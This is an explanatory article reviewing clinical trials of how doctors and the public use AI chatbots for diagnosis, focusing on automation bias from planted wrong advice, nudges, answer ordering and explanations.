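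### Newer models and real patients

The trials in the table used vignettes and models from 2023 and 2024. Research published in 2026 goes beyond some of these limits, but mostly by testing the model without a doctor.

The most prominent example, a study by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science*, tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers gave the model and two experienced doctors the electronic records of real emergency patients in Boston, with only the information available at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). At initial triage, the model's diagnosis was correct or nearly so for 67.1% of 76 patients, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the doctors, epocrates reports.

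Using real records avoids the objection that clinicians had tidied up the vignettes beforehand. But the comparison doesn't show what a doctor would do with the model's suggestions, because the doctors worked without the model. The doctors and the model also worked from text alone, whereas a doctor in an emergency department can look at the patient. The researchers call for prospective trials in patient care.

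According to epocrates, o1-preview alone scored 89% on cases about treatment decisions, while doctors with GPT-4 scored 41%. That gap is far wider than the one Goh and colleagues found for diagnosis. But the doctors had the older model, so the gap reflects improvement between models as well as any failure by the doctors to use the advice.

HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which current LLMs were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. This does not necessarily contradict the emergency results, because a model can score poorly on an early list and still do better than a doctor with the same sparse information. Still, a chatbot that names one likely disease but omits a dangerous alternative is harder for a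 doctor to use safely than one would expect from its accuracy on the final diagnosis.

There is less evidence from actual patient care. Roemer and colleagues cite a large primary care study in Kenya, published in 2025, in which AI decision support led to 16% fewer diagnostic errors. They cite it in arguing that such tools should be built into the patient's electronic record, so that doctors would have less to type in. That would help with poor prompts and missing facts, but doctors could still dismiss correct advice.

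As models improve, dismissing their answers does more harm, because there are more cases in which only the AI is right. It is still unclear whether doctors today use stronger models any better than doctors used GPT-4 in 2023. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, with 72 AI-trained doctors, but their trial was about preventing over-reliance.

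## Trained doctors given wrong chatbot advice

Qazi and colleagues at LUMS in Lahore measured how much wrong chatbot advice worsens the diagnostic reasoning of doctors who have been taught to check it, before testing ways to prevent over-reliance. They ran the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, between 20 June and 15 August 2025 and published it in NEJM AI in 2026.

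The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had taken the same kind of 20-hour AI course as the doctors in the earlier Pakistani trial. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could use their ordinary resources and open a GPT-4o recommendation for each vignette. Half the doctors got the recommendations as GPT-4o had written them. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations and shuffled the vignettes to make a pattern harder to spot.

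The planted errors were meant to be "subtle yet clinically significant" and ones that trained doctors should be able to identify, according to the trial's registration, as copied in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. The abstract describes the other group's advice as error-free, but this only means that the researchers added no errors to it, and GPT-4o may have made some.

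NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the advice. The recommendations were already written, so the doctors' skill at prompting mattered little. The trial therefore mainly tested how well they judged the chatbot's output, the skill that the multiple-choice tests of AI literacy barely measure.

### How the doctors scored

Three doctors who did not know which group a participant was in marked the answers.

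| | Unmodified advice | Errors planted in three vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The intervals are wide, as expected with 22 doctors in each group, but neither comes near zero. Wrong advice clearly led to worse answers than unmodified advice did.

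The size of the first difference depends a good deal on the marking scheme. The doctors answered the same kinds of question as in the US trial of GPT-4, but according to MedPath's copy of the registration, the best top diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable one earned nine, and each correct item elsewhere earned only one. If each diagnosis could earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the maximum score was 30 and the top diagnosis accounted for 60% of it.

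On that reading, the top diagnosis accounts for about 11 of the 14 points (0.6 × 18.3). The rest of the doctors' reasoning also got worse, but by less, around 7 or 8 points on its own scale. Doctors who read the flawed advice apparently still listed sensible findings and next steps, but more often settled on the wrong disease.

The researchers first planned a different scoring scheme. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025), registered in April 2025, gave the top diagnosis at most two points out of roughly 23. Under that scheme, the same answers would have produced a difference of perhaps 8 points. MedPath's copy dates from when the trial was still recruiting, so the researchers didn't change the weights after seeing the full results. The heavier weighting is also easy to defend, since the final diagnosis affects a patient more than the list of findings does. But these percentages shouldn't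 be compared with those from the US trial, where the final diagnosis counted for much less.

### The cost of a single wrong recommendation

The 14-point difference is an average over all six vignettes, although the advice differed in only three of them. If the doctors did equally well on the other three, the whole loss came from the flawed ones, where it must have been twice as large. And if doctors who never opened the advice lost nothing, the loss among those who did was larger again:

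| Estimated loss | All six vignettes | The three flawed vignettes | The three flawed vignettes, doctors who consulted the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 14 points | 28 points | 40 points |
| Top diagnosis | 18 points | 37 points | 52 points |

These are rough estimates. Doctors who chose to consult GPT-4o may have been less confident and would have done worse anyway. The planted errors may also have affected the three clean vignettes, because a doctor who noticed one error might have stopped believing the correct advice. Part of the loss would then come from under-reliance. Still, the estimates are a better guide than the headline figure to how a wrong recommendation affects a doctor who reads it.

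Many doctors were not misled. Subtracting 37 points from the other group's 90.5% gives a correct top diagnosis in roughly 54% of the flawed vignettes.

### Lost help or added harm

The trial had no group working without AI. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists only the two groups described above, and both had access to GPT-4o's recommendations. The difference between them therefore doesn't show how doctors using AI compare with doctors working without it.

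Let *G* be the score with good advice, *B* the score with bad advice and *N* the score with no advice. The trial measured *G* − *B*, which has two parts:

$$G - B = (G - N) + (N - B)$$

The first part is the help doctors lost because the advice on that vignette was no longer good. The second part is the harm the bad advice did compared with no advice, and only this part can be over-reliance.

Suppose that *G* is 90% and *B* is 54%, as estimated above for the top diagnosis. If the doctors would have named the right disease in 80% of these cases on their own, bad advice lowered their accuracy by 26 points, and good advice would have raised it by 10. If they would have managed 54% on their own, the flawed advice had no net effect on their accuracy, and the whole 36-point gap is the improvement they would have gained from good advice. If they would have managed only 45%, even the flawed advice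 helped, perhaps because it still contained relevant findings or alternatives.

The abstract concludes that wrong recommendations lowered the doctors' performance "by inducing automation bias". This conclusion holds only if *N* is clearly above *B*, and the trial did not measure *N*.

In an earlier trial at the same university, trained doctors gained from unaltered GPT-4o help, and those without it scored 43%. That trial gave the final diagnosis much less weight, so its scores are on a different scale from the 73% in the flawed-advice group. Using 43% as the missing *N* would suggest a large benefit for that group, but it could mislead in either direction.

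Some harm is still likely. The researchers chose errors they thought trained doctors could catch, which suggests the cases were within the doctors' ability. Other research has also found that bad AI advice can be worse than none. In an imaging study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, predictions from a systematically biased AI model lowered clinicians' accuracy from baseline to 61.7%. That study involved a different kind of software and a different task, so it supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size here.

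The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the damage. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 25. The trial does show that 20 hours of training, which a hospital might assume is enough, did not make doctors immune to wrong advice. A shorter course seems unlikely to do better. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through cases with a chatbot. They did not reliably tell its helpful influence from its harmful influence.

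### Errors in half the cases

Like the mammogram experiment, the trial used an artificially high error rate, with flaws in three of the six recommendations. By comparison, Medical Economics reports that 21 LLMs tested on 29 vignettes gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given complete information.

If a model is wrong in one case in ten and each error lowers the doctor's accuracy on that case by 28 points, the average loss is about 3 points, and the doctor may gain from good advice in the other nine cases. The 14-point figure therefore can't be used to estimate how GPT-4o, or any other model, affects doctors' accuracy in practice.

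But the same 21 models failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. A doctor who asks an LLM what else a patient might have will therefore get flawed advice far more often than one who asks only for the most likely diagnosis.

Each error could also do more harm as errors become rarer. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system is highly reliable, and so miss the few errors it does make. A doctor in the Lahore trial could see three bad recommendations in little over an hour, and so had more reason to be suspicious than a doctor whose chatbot has been right for a month. If this difference matters, the estimate of 28 points per error is too low for everyday use.

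On the other hand, a model's own errors probably occur more often in difficult cases, where the doctor may not have a right answer to be talked out of. The researchers could put their errors in any case, including those that doctors would have solved alone. But models can also fail on easier cases. In the German student trial, GPT-4o got a rheumatoid arthritis case wrong, although the disease is common and most of the students had recognised it.

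GPT-4o's age matters less in this trial than in the others because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors would still have to notice the ones it made.

### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu make the more basic objection that the effect resembles the known influence of inaccurate information from any source. Doctors may also go wrong because a referral letter names the wrong disease or a senior colleague suggests one on the ward round, and nobody would call that automation bias. If GPT-4o's errors mislead doctors to the same extent, the trial has measured how people respond to plausible wrong suggestions, whether or not they come from a machine.

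The trial can't show whether the doctors would have followed the same wrong advice from a colleague, because all the advice came from GPT-4o and the doctors knew it. Even if they would have, the practical warning still applies. A missed diagnosis is just as bad for the patient whether the wrong advice came from a chatbot or a colleague. Unlike a colleague, one flawed model can also give the same wrong suggestion to thousands of doctors.

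The best remedy depends on why doctors follow wrong advice. If they defer to AI because they overrate it, a course on how LLMs fail should help. If they are drawn to any suggested diagnosis, whatever its source, that course wouldn't address the cause, and it would make more sense to have them write down their own diagnosis before they see another.

To isolate automation bias, a study would have to give doctors the same wrong advice, word for word, and tell half of them that it came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI. If the doctors who think it came from an AI score lower, the difference is due to the source. Equal scores would support the argument made by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

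The experiment should also include correct advice under both labels. Suppose doctors accept 60% of wrong suggestions labelled as the AI's and 45% of those labelled as a colleague's. If they also accept more of the correct suggestions labelled as the AI's, they favour the AI in general, which would be reasonable if it is usually better than the colleague. If they accept correct suggestions equally often under both labels, they are worse at catching errors when the advice is labelled as the AI's. A third group without advice would provide the missing *N*.

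Even this would test only the effect of the label. LLMs also write at greater length and with more assurance than a busy colleague. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as plausible the concern that such fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers could test it by also varying the style, so that some doctors read a polished recommendation and others read a hasty note with the same content.

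Such an experiment would need many more doctors. The Lahore researchers planned on 25 per group, which they calculated was enough to detect a difference of 8 points. Whether wrong advice comes from an AI or a colleague probably makes less difference than whether the advice is wrong or right. Detecting a difference of 4 points would take four times as many doctors, or about 100 per group.

### An AI's labels against the treatment results

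In the Lahore trial, doctors could catch the errors only if they knew enough medicine. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) examined a situation that should have been easier, because the doctors could see the evidence against the AI.

Two online experiments included a total of 223 doctors, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The doctors imagined treating a fictional rare disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

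The classification was meaningless, because patients with either label had the same chance of recovery. In the first experiment the drug worked moderately well for both types of patient, and in the second it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated its effectiveness for each type from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

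| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Doctors' rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Doctors' rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

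In both experiments, the doctors gave the drug far more often to patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and at the end they still believed it worked better for those patients. If the drug had been real, many patients in the first experiment would have missed a useful treatment because of a false label.

The treatment rates are averages over all 60 patients, so they don't show whether doctors began to treat the two groups more alike as the results came in. The final ratings are better evidence that the doctors hadn't learned.

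It is less clear than the paper suggests that the doctors should have learned the AI was wrong, at least in the first experiment. The average doctor gave the drug to about 27 patients with the "high" label and 17 with the "low" label. In samples that small, observed recovery rates will often differ by 15 percentage points or more by chance, even if the true rates are equal. A doctor who trusted the AI at the start therefore saw too few patients to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. She also chose to leave only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so she had almost no one to compare the treated ones with.

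In the second experiment, the average doctor saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate. Chance could make an ineffective drug seem to add 10 or 20 points, but it can't explain the 47 or 68 points that the doctors gave it.

The ratings also hardly changed between the experiments, although recovery without the drug rose from 20% to 70%. Ratings for "high sensitivity" patients stayed close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The doctors may have been rating how often patients recovered after taking the drug and paying little attention to how many recovered without it. Most of the patients did recover, which made the useless drug look effective, although Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes the doctors as ignoring evidence that their patients had not healed.

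Vinas and colleagues call this a causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. It would be a mistake about the drug even if no AI were involved. The AI's effect is the difference of about 20 points between the two labels.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies to that gap as well, because no group of doctors saw the same labels from a human source. An earlier study by the same researchers strengthens the objection. They gave a similar task to anonymous internet users, without explicitly saying that an AI had made the classifications, and found the same pattern. People seem to follow a classification they are given, whatever its source. The two studies had different kinds of participants, though, so they can't replace a direct comparison.

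The doctors' opinions of AI did not explain their behaviour either. In the first experiment, they rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and those who rated it higher did not follow it significantly more often. Their general attitudes to AI made no significant difference.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. Doctors normally work with classifications and protocols that other people have tested, and they have good reasons not to overrule them after a few dozen patients. Nobody told the participants whether this AI had been validated, and because the disease was invented, they had no medical knowledge to check its labels against. They also saw the AI's label before making each decision. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a separate study in which doctors deferred more to an AI when they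 saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment.

The lead author, Aranzazu Viñas, told Digital Health Insights that she recommended training in critical thinking because it has reduced causal illusions in the past. In this task, that would mean teaching doctors to leave some patients in each group untreated and compare the results. Doctors can do this with an invented drug, but they can't withhold treatment from real patients just to check the software, so someone has to test the classification before doctors receive it.

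## Changing how advice is shown so that doctors check it

Twenty hours of training did not stop doctors in Lahore from following planted errors in a chatbot's advice, so Qazi and colleagues next tried changing how the advice appeared on screen. They tested a behavioural nudge, which changes how people see their options without removing any. The trial began in January 2026, and the researchers posted the results as a preprint on 2 June 2026, before any journal had reviewed them.

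All 72 doctors had taken a course on using LLMs. Each worked on six vignettes and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for any of them. As in the earlier trial with 44 doctors, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

### An accuracy figure and a traffic light

One group of doctors saw only the recommendations. When doctors in the other group opened a recommendation, they saw a figure at the top for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. The researchers wanted this figure to remind doctors that the model makes mistakes. They were drawing on anchoring, an effect in which people tend to judge what comes next against the first number they see. Below the figure, the advice came with a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light for that case.

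According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues planned to set the lights by having three LLMs from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 95, 90 and 60 average about 82, which is below 85%, so the light is red. If the third rating is 85 instead, the average is 90 and the light is orange. The light is green only if all three models give a rating of 100, so doctors probably saw few green lights, and much of the correct advice must have come with a light signaling caution.

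The rule compares confidence in one case with accuracy over many cases. This makes sense only if the confidence ratings are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the advice rated at 80% confidence is right. The researchers averaged three models so that one badly calibrated model would have less effect.

### One result for right and wrong advice

Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be slight or large. In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered doctors' scores by 14 points. The nudge may have recovered about half of such a loss, but the trials used different models, so the comparison is rough.

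The abstract reports one difference across all six vignettes, without separate results for right and wrong advice. This is a serious gap because a nudge that makes doctors reject more wrong advice may also make them reject more right advice. If the nudge had no effect on scores for the three vignettes with right advice, it must have raised scores on the other three by about 15 points. If it lowered scores by 5 points where the advice was right, the gain on the other three must have been about 20 points.

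In a trial where half the advice is wrong, the nudge could raise the average score by 7.6 points whether or not it lowers scores when the advice is right. But with a chatbot that is wrong in one case in ten, a doctor's average score would rise by 1.5 points if the nudge did no harm when the advice was right, and fall by 2.5 points if it lowered scores in those cases by 5 points. Qazi and colleagues planned to compare the nudge's effect under the different colours, which should help show which estimate is closer.

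The trial also can't show which part of the nudge worked, because the same doctors saw both parts. The accuracy figure is the same in every case, so it can make a doctor more or less cautious in general, but only the light can help her tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

The errors in the trial may have been easier to detect than those in a clinic would be. People had written them into ChatGPT's advice, and one of the three LLMs rating that advice was GPT-5.1, the model that had generated it. A model may well detect an error that someone else has inserted but give a high rating to its own mistake. The other two models could make the same mistake, since LLMs are trained on much of the same text. The light would then stay orange when it should be red.

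False alarms would also be more of a problem in a clinic than in the trial. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the advice is wrong, as in the trial, about 89% of red lights mark a real error, but if only 5% is wrong, about 30% do. Doctors who find that most red lights are false alarms may stop looking at them, and a single session with six cases is too short to show whether this happens.

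### When a warning helps and when it harms

A warning that lowers acceptance of all advice can help with one AI system and harm with another, as an example with invented numbers shows. A doctor working alone is right in 70% of cases, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Without the warning, she switches to the AI's answer 80% of the time when only the AI is right, and 50% of the time when only she is right. With the warning, these rates fall to 70% and 30%.

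Let *A* and *H* again be the cases per 100 in which only the AI or only the doctor is right. The warning changes her number of right answers by

$$0.2H - 0.1A$$

| AI accuracy | Only the AI right (*A*) | Only the doctor right (*H*) | Right answers saved | Right answers lost | Net change per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 35 | 7.0 | 1.5 | +5.5 |
| 80% | 24 | 14 | 2.8 | 2.4 | +0.4 |
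| 90% | 27 | 7 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −1.3 |
| 95% | 28.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 2.9 | −2.2 |

The warning stops helping when the AI's accuracy reaches about 82%. A warning that helps when a hospital adopts it could therefore do harm after the next model upgrade, even if the doctors and the warning itself haven't changed.

The doctor in this example gets better at telling good advice from bad, with the sum of relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) rising from 1.3 to 1.4. She still does worse with a very accurate AI because she has few right answers to protect from wrong advice and many right AI answers that she could wrongly reject.

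The doctor and the AI probably tend to fail on the same difficult cases. This would lower the threshold, because *A* and *H* would shrink by the same number of cases, and each case lost from *H* matters twice as much here. But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If following wrong advice usually meant a missed cancer and rejecting right advice usually meant an unnecessary test, the warning could be worth having even with an AI that is right 90% of the time.

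### Whether the doctor or the AI answers first

A simpler change is to change the order in which the doctor and the AI give their views. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. Nature Medicine published the study, led from Columbia University, in August 2026.

The lay people judged whether each photograph showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The doctors had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for images of a range of skin diseases. Each person saw 12 images with predictions from a classifier that the researchers had trained. The classifier was right on exactly ten of the 12 images for lay people and on an average of nine or ten for doctors.

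Some participants answered before they saw the AI's prediction and could then revise their answer. The others saw the image and the prediction together, answered, and then reconsidered with the prediction hidden. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and doctors did worse if they had seen its prediction first. Xu told Columbia DBMI that doctors deferred especially strongly when the early prediction came with an LLM-written explanation.

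A trial in npj Digital Medicine, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, seems to favour the opposite order. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors a customised version of GPT-4 between December 2024 and January 2025. They used the same vignettes and scoring as Goh and colleagues' trial, in which ordinary GPT-4 had raised scores by only two points.

In one group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before answering. In the other, 43 doctors answered using their usual resources, then pasted in the case and their answers. The system then gave these doctors its own analysis and a summary of where it matched or differed from their answers, which they could revise.

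Doctors who saw the AI's view before answering scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%. That difference could easily be chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points, with positive values favouring AI first). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

These results are compatible with the skin study because the two studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues found harm when the AI was wrong. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their system scored almost 90% on its own, so doctors who deferred to it more would usually have done better. Seeing the AI's answer first probably makes doctors accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong, and having them answer first works like the warning in the illustration. This is an inference, because Everett and colleagues did not measure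 deference separately.

Their transcripts suggest another explanation for the 8.9 points. When doctors pasted in their own answers, the AI tended to repeat them, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first and 3% when the AI had answered first. Doctors who answered first may therefore have received a less useful second opinion. The doctor's answer could not influence the classifier in the skin study, because its only input was the image. A hospital could get the same protection by having the doctor record her answer where the chatbot can't access it.

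Both groups did better than the 75% that doctors scored with ordinary resources. However, that baseline consists of the first answers of the doctors who later revised them with AI. Some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time, and the study had no group that did so without AI for comparison. After the doctors consulted the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

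Everett and colleagues found a larger gain than Goh and colleagues did, and they credit the workflow because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. This fits the suggestion that poor prompting held doctors back in the earlier trial, since a facilitator in the later one showed every doctor how to paste in the whole case. But the later trial had far fewer first-time users of generative AI, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

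### Cognitive forcing and what it costs

Requiring users to answer before they see the advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they use its output. Other forms make users wait for the advice or ask for it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested all three in a 2021 online experiment on nutrition with 199 people. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation.

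Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so cognitive forcing may do the least for users who are least inclined to check.

Raees and Papangelis describe how people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the value of getting it right. People are therefore less likely to over-rely on AI when writing an email to their boss than when judging the sentiment of a tweet. This would explain why it works to have doctors reach their own answer before seeing the AI's, since comparing the two then takes little extra effort.

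The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial did not seem to mind answering first. Of those who answered before seeing the AI's advice, 98% said they enjoyed working with the tool and 95% said they would use it in their daily work, compared with 96% on both questions for those who saw the advice first. But these doctors had volunteered for a paid one-hour session on AI, so they may have been more patient with it than a doctor with a full waiting room would be.

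The extra time could be the larger drawback. Doctors who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. Six of the 43 did not follow the instructions in every case, for example by pasting in only the vignette. Without those six, the difference was 92 seconds, or about half an hour over 20 patients. That figure is tentative because the researchers decided on this comparison after the trial. The six doctors show that some people will skip a step like this when the software lets them.

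Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a proposal, based on the skin study, to have users commit to a possible diagnosis before the AI points out other conditions to consider. A doctor could benefit from such a list without having to decide whether to give up her own answer. The list would be less helpful if her first answer was wrong and she didn't take the alternatives seriously.

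### Why explanations persuade even when the advice is wrong

Explanations might reduce over-reliance, since a user who can see the AI's reasons should be able to spot the bad ones. Xu and colleagues tested this by showing each participant one of four displays. All four included the AI's prediction and its confidence. Three of them also included either a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that can process images.

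The table shows how much lay people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's output.

| Added to the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The kinds of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The LLM's explanations still gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 images. If the effects in the table stayed the same, the LLM's explanations would be worse than no explanation only when the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

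However, accuracy alone makes AI look safer than it is for this task. Most of the lay people's improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

The explanations persuaded people whether the classifier was right or wrong, because GPT-4V received the classifier's prediction and wrote reasons for it either way. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. GPT-4V mostly applied ambiguous criteria in favour of the prediction it had been given, and rarely invented features. Readers without medical training could not tell that the criteria were ambiguous.

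An explanation produced in this way is weak evidence that the prediction is right, because wrong predictions get explanations too. Someone who knows the subject can check the stated reasons against the image and her own knowledge, but others may treat the explanation itself as further evidence. According to Zewe, lay people even found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

Doctors, by contrast, gained most from the prediction alone and least from the LLM's explanations. Wrong advice did not lower their accuracy overall, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. But doctors working alone put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, so on most images they had no correct answer that wrong advice could change. The order effect also shows that their resilience had limits.

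A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task gives better evidence that experience helps. Columbia DBMI reports that the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the doctors did, which agrees with the mammogram experiment.

Explanations have helped specialists in some studies. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with AI predictions and explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013), whatever their level of experience. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), an earlier study of a similar system, found that explanations raised clinicians' trust but not their accuracy. That system pointed to features that dermatologists look for, and their trust rose more when its reasons overlapped with their own.

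Explanations in a specialist's own terms are easier for her to check, so they could plausibly reduce over-reliance. But they could also persuade her more, and average accuracy could rise in either case. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, as in the table for lay people.

### What worked in other experiments

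Raees and Papangelis also sorted the interventions in their 22 studies by effect on appropriate reliance. They list cognitive forcing, second opinions and greater cognitive effort as helpful. Deductive explanations, which reason from general rules to the case at hand, also helped. Explanations that gave examples or highlighted features had no effect, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty.

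Their list of negative influences contains task difficulty, a poor first impression of the AI, self-assessment and domain knowledge. Most of these are circumstances rather than remedies, but they matter for design. For example, a doctor may under-rely on a new system for some time if it fails on their first case. It is surprising that domain knowledge is on the list, since more experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better in the mammogram and skin studies. That entry comes from a single study, and few of the 22 studies tested experts, so it is a poor guide to how medical knowledge affects doctors.

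The list also counts findings and doesn't estimate the size of the effects. Most entries are based on only one or two studies, and an intervention with "no effect" in a small experiment may have had an effect too small for that experiment to detect.

The finding on uncertainty displays has some support from Vaccaro and colleagues' larger meta-analysis, but it seems to conflict with the Lahore trial, where doctors did better with an accuracy figure and a confidence light. The light may have worked more like a second opinion than a display of ChatGPT's own uncertainty, because two of the three ratings came from other companies' models. If that is why it helped, a hospital that uses a cheaper light based on ChatGPT's own confidence might see no benefit.

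## Members of the public using chatbots for symptoms: the Oxford trial

Most members of the public can't check a chatbot's advice against medical training, as doctors can, and they also have to decide which of their symptoms to type in. Many still consult chatbots about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that nearly all Americans who do so find the information helpful. But people can find information helpful without making better decisions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots improved the decisions of 1,298 adults in the UK.

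### Ten patients on paper

The researchers, led from the University of Oxford, wrote ten vignettes about health problems that people might face at home, ranging from a common cold and an allergy to a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Each vignette also included irrelevant details, such as what the student was studying, so participants had to work out what mattered.

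Three doctors revised the vignettes until they agreed on the right disposition for each, meaning the level of care the patient should choose. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers merged the four lists and counted a participant's answer as right if it named at least one condition on the merged list.

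The trial ran online between 21 August and 14 October 2024, and each participant worked through up to two vignettes. Three groups had to consult a chatbot at least once per vignette. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

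### People with and without a chatbot

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the vignettes and asked it the same two questions. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users named one in about a third of cases, the control group did so in about 47%. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had flagged. The upper limit on the chatbot users' scores for dispositions was 44.2%, which some secondary accounts misreport as the control group's score for conditions.

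The four groups chose the right disposition about equally often, 43.0% of the time overall. Guessing among the five options would be right 20% of the time. With 600 answers per group, the trial could easily have missed a true difference of five percentage points between one chatbot and the control group, but it found no sign of a large benefit. People in all four groups tended to choose too low a level of care, which is more dangerous than choosing too high a level.

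Most of the shortfall on dispositions came from the models' own mistakes. Someone who pasted in the whole vignette and copied the model's choice would have been right about 56% of the time, which is about 44 points short of a perfect score. People in the trial were right about 43% of the time, so conversation accounted for about 13 more points of the shortfall. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times report, Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham suggests that models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports, with much less exposure to the open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make through experience. The scoring was also strict, because choosing the emergency department when the doctors wanted an ambulance counted as wrong, just as staying at home did.

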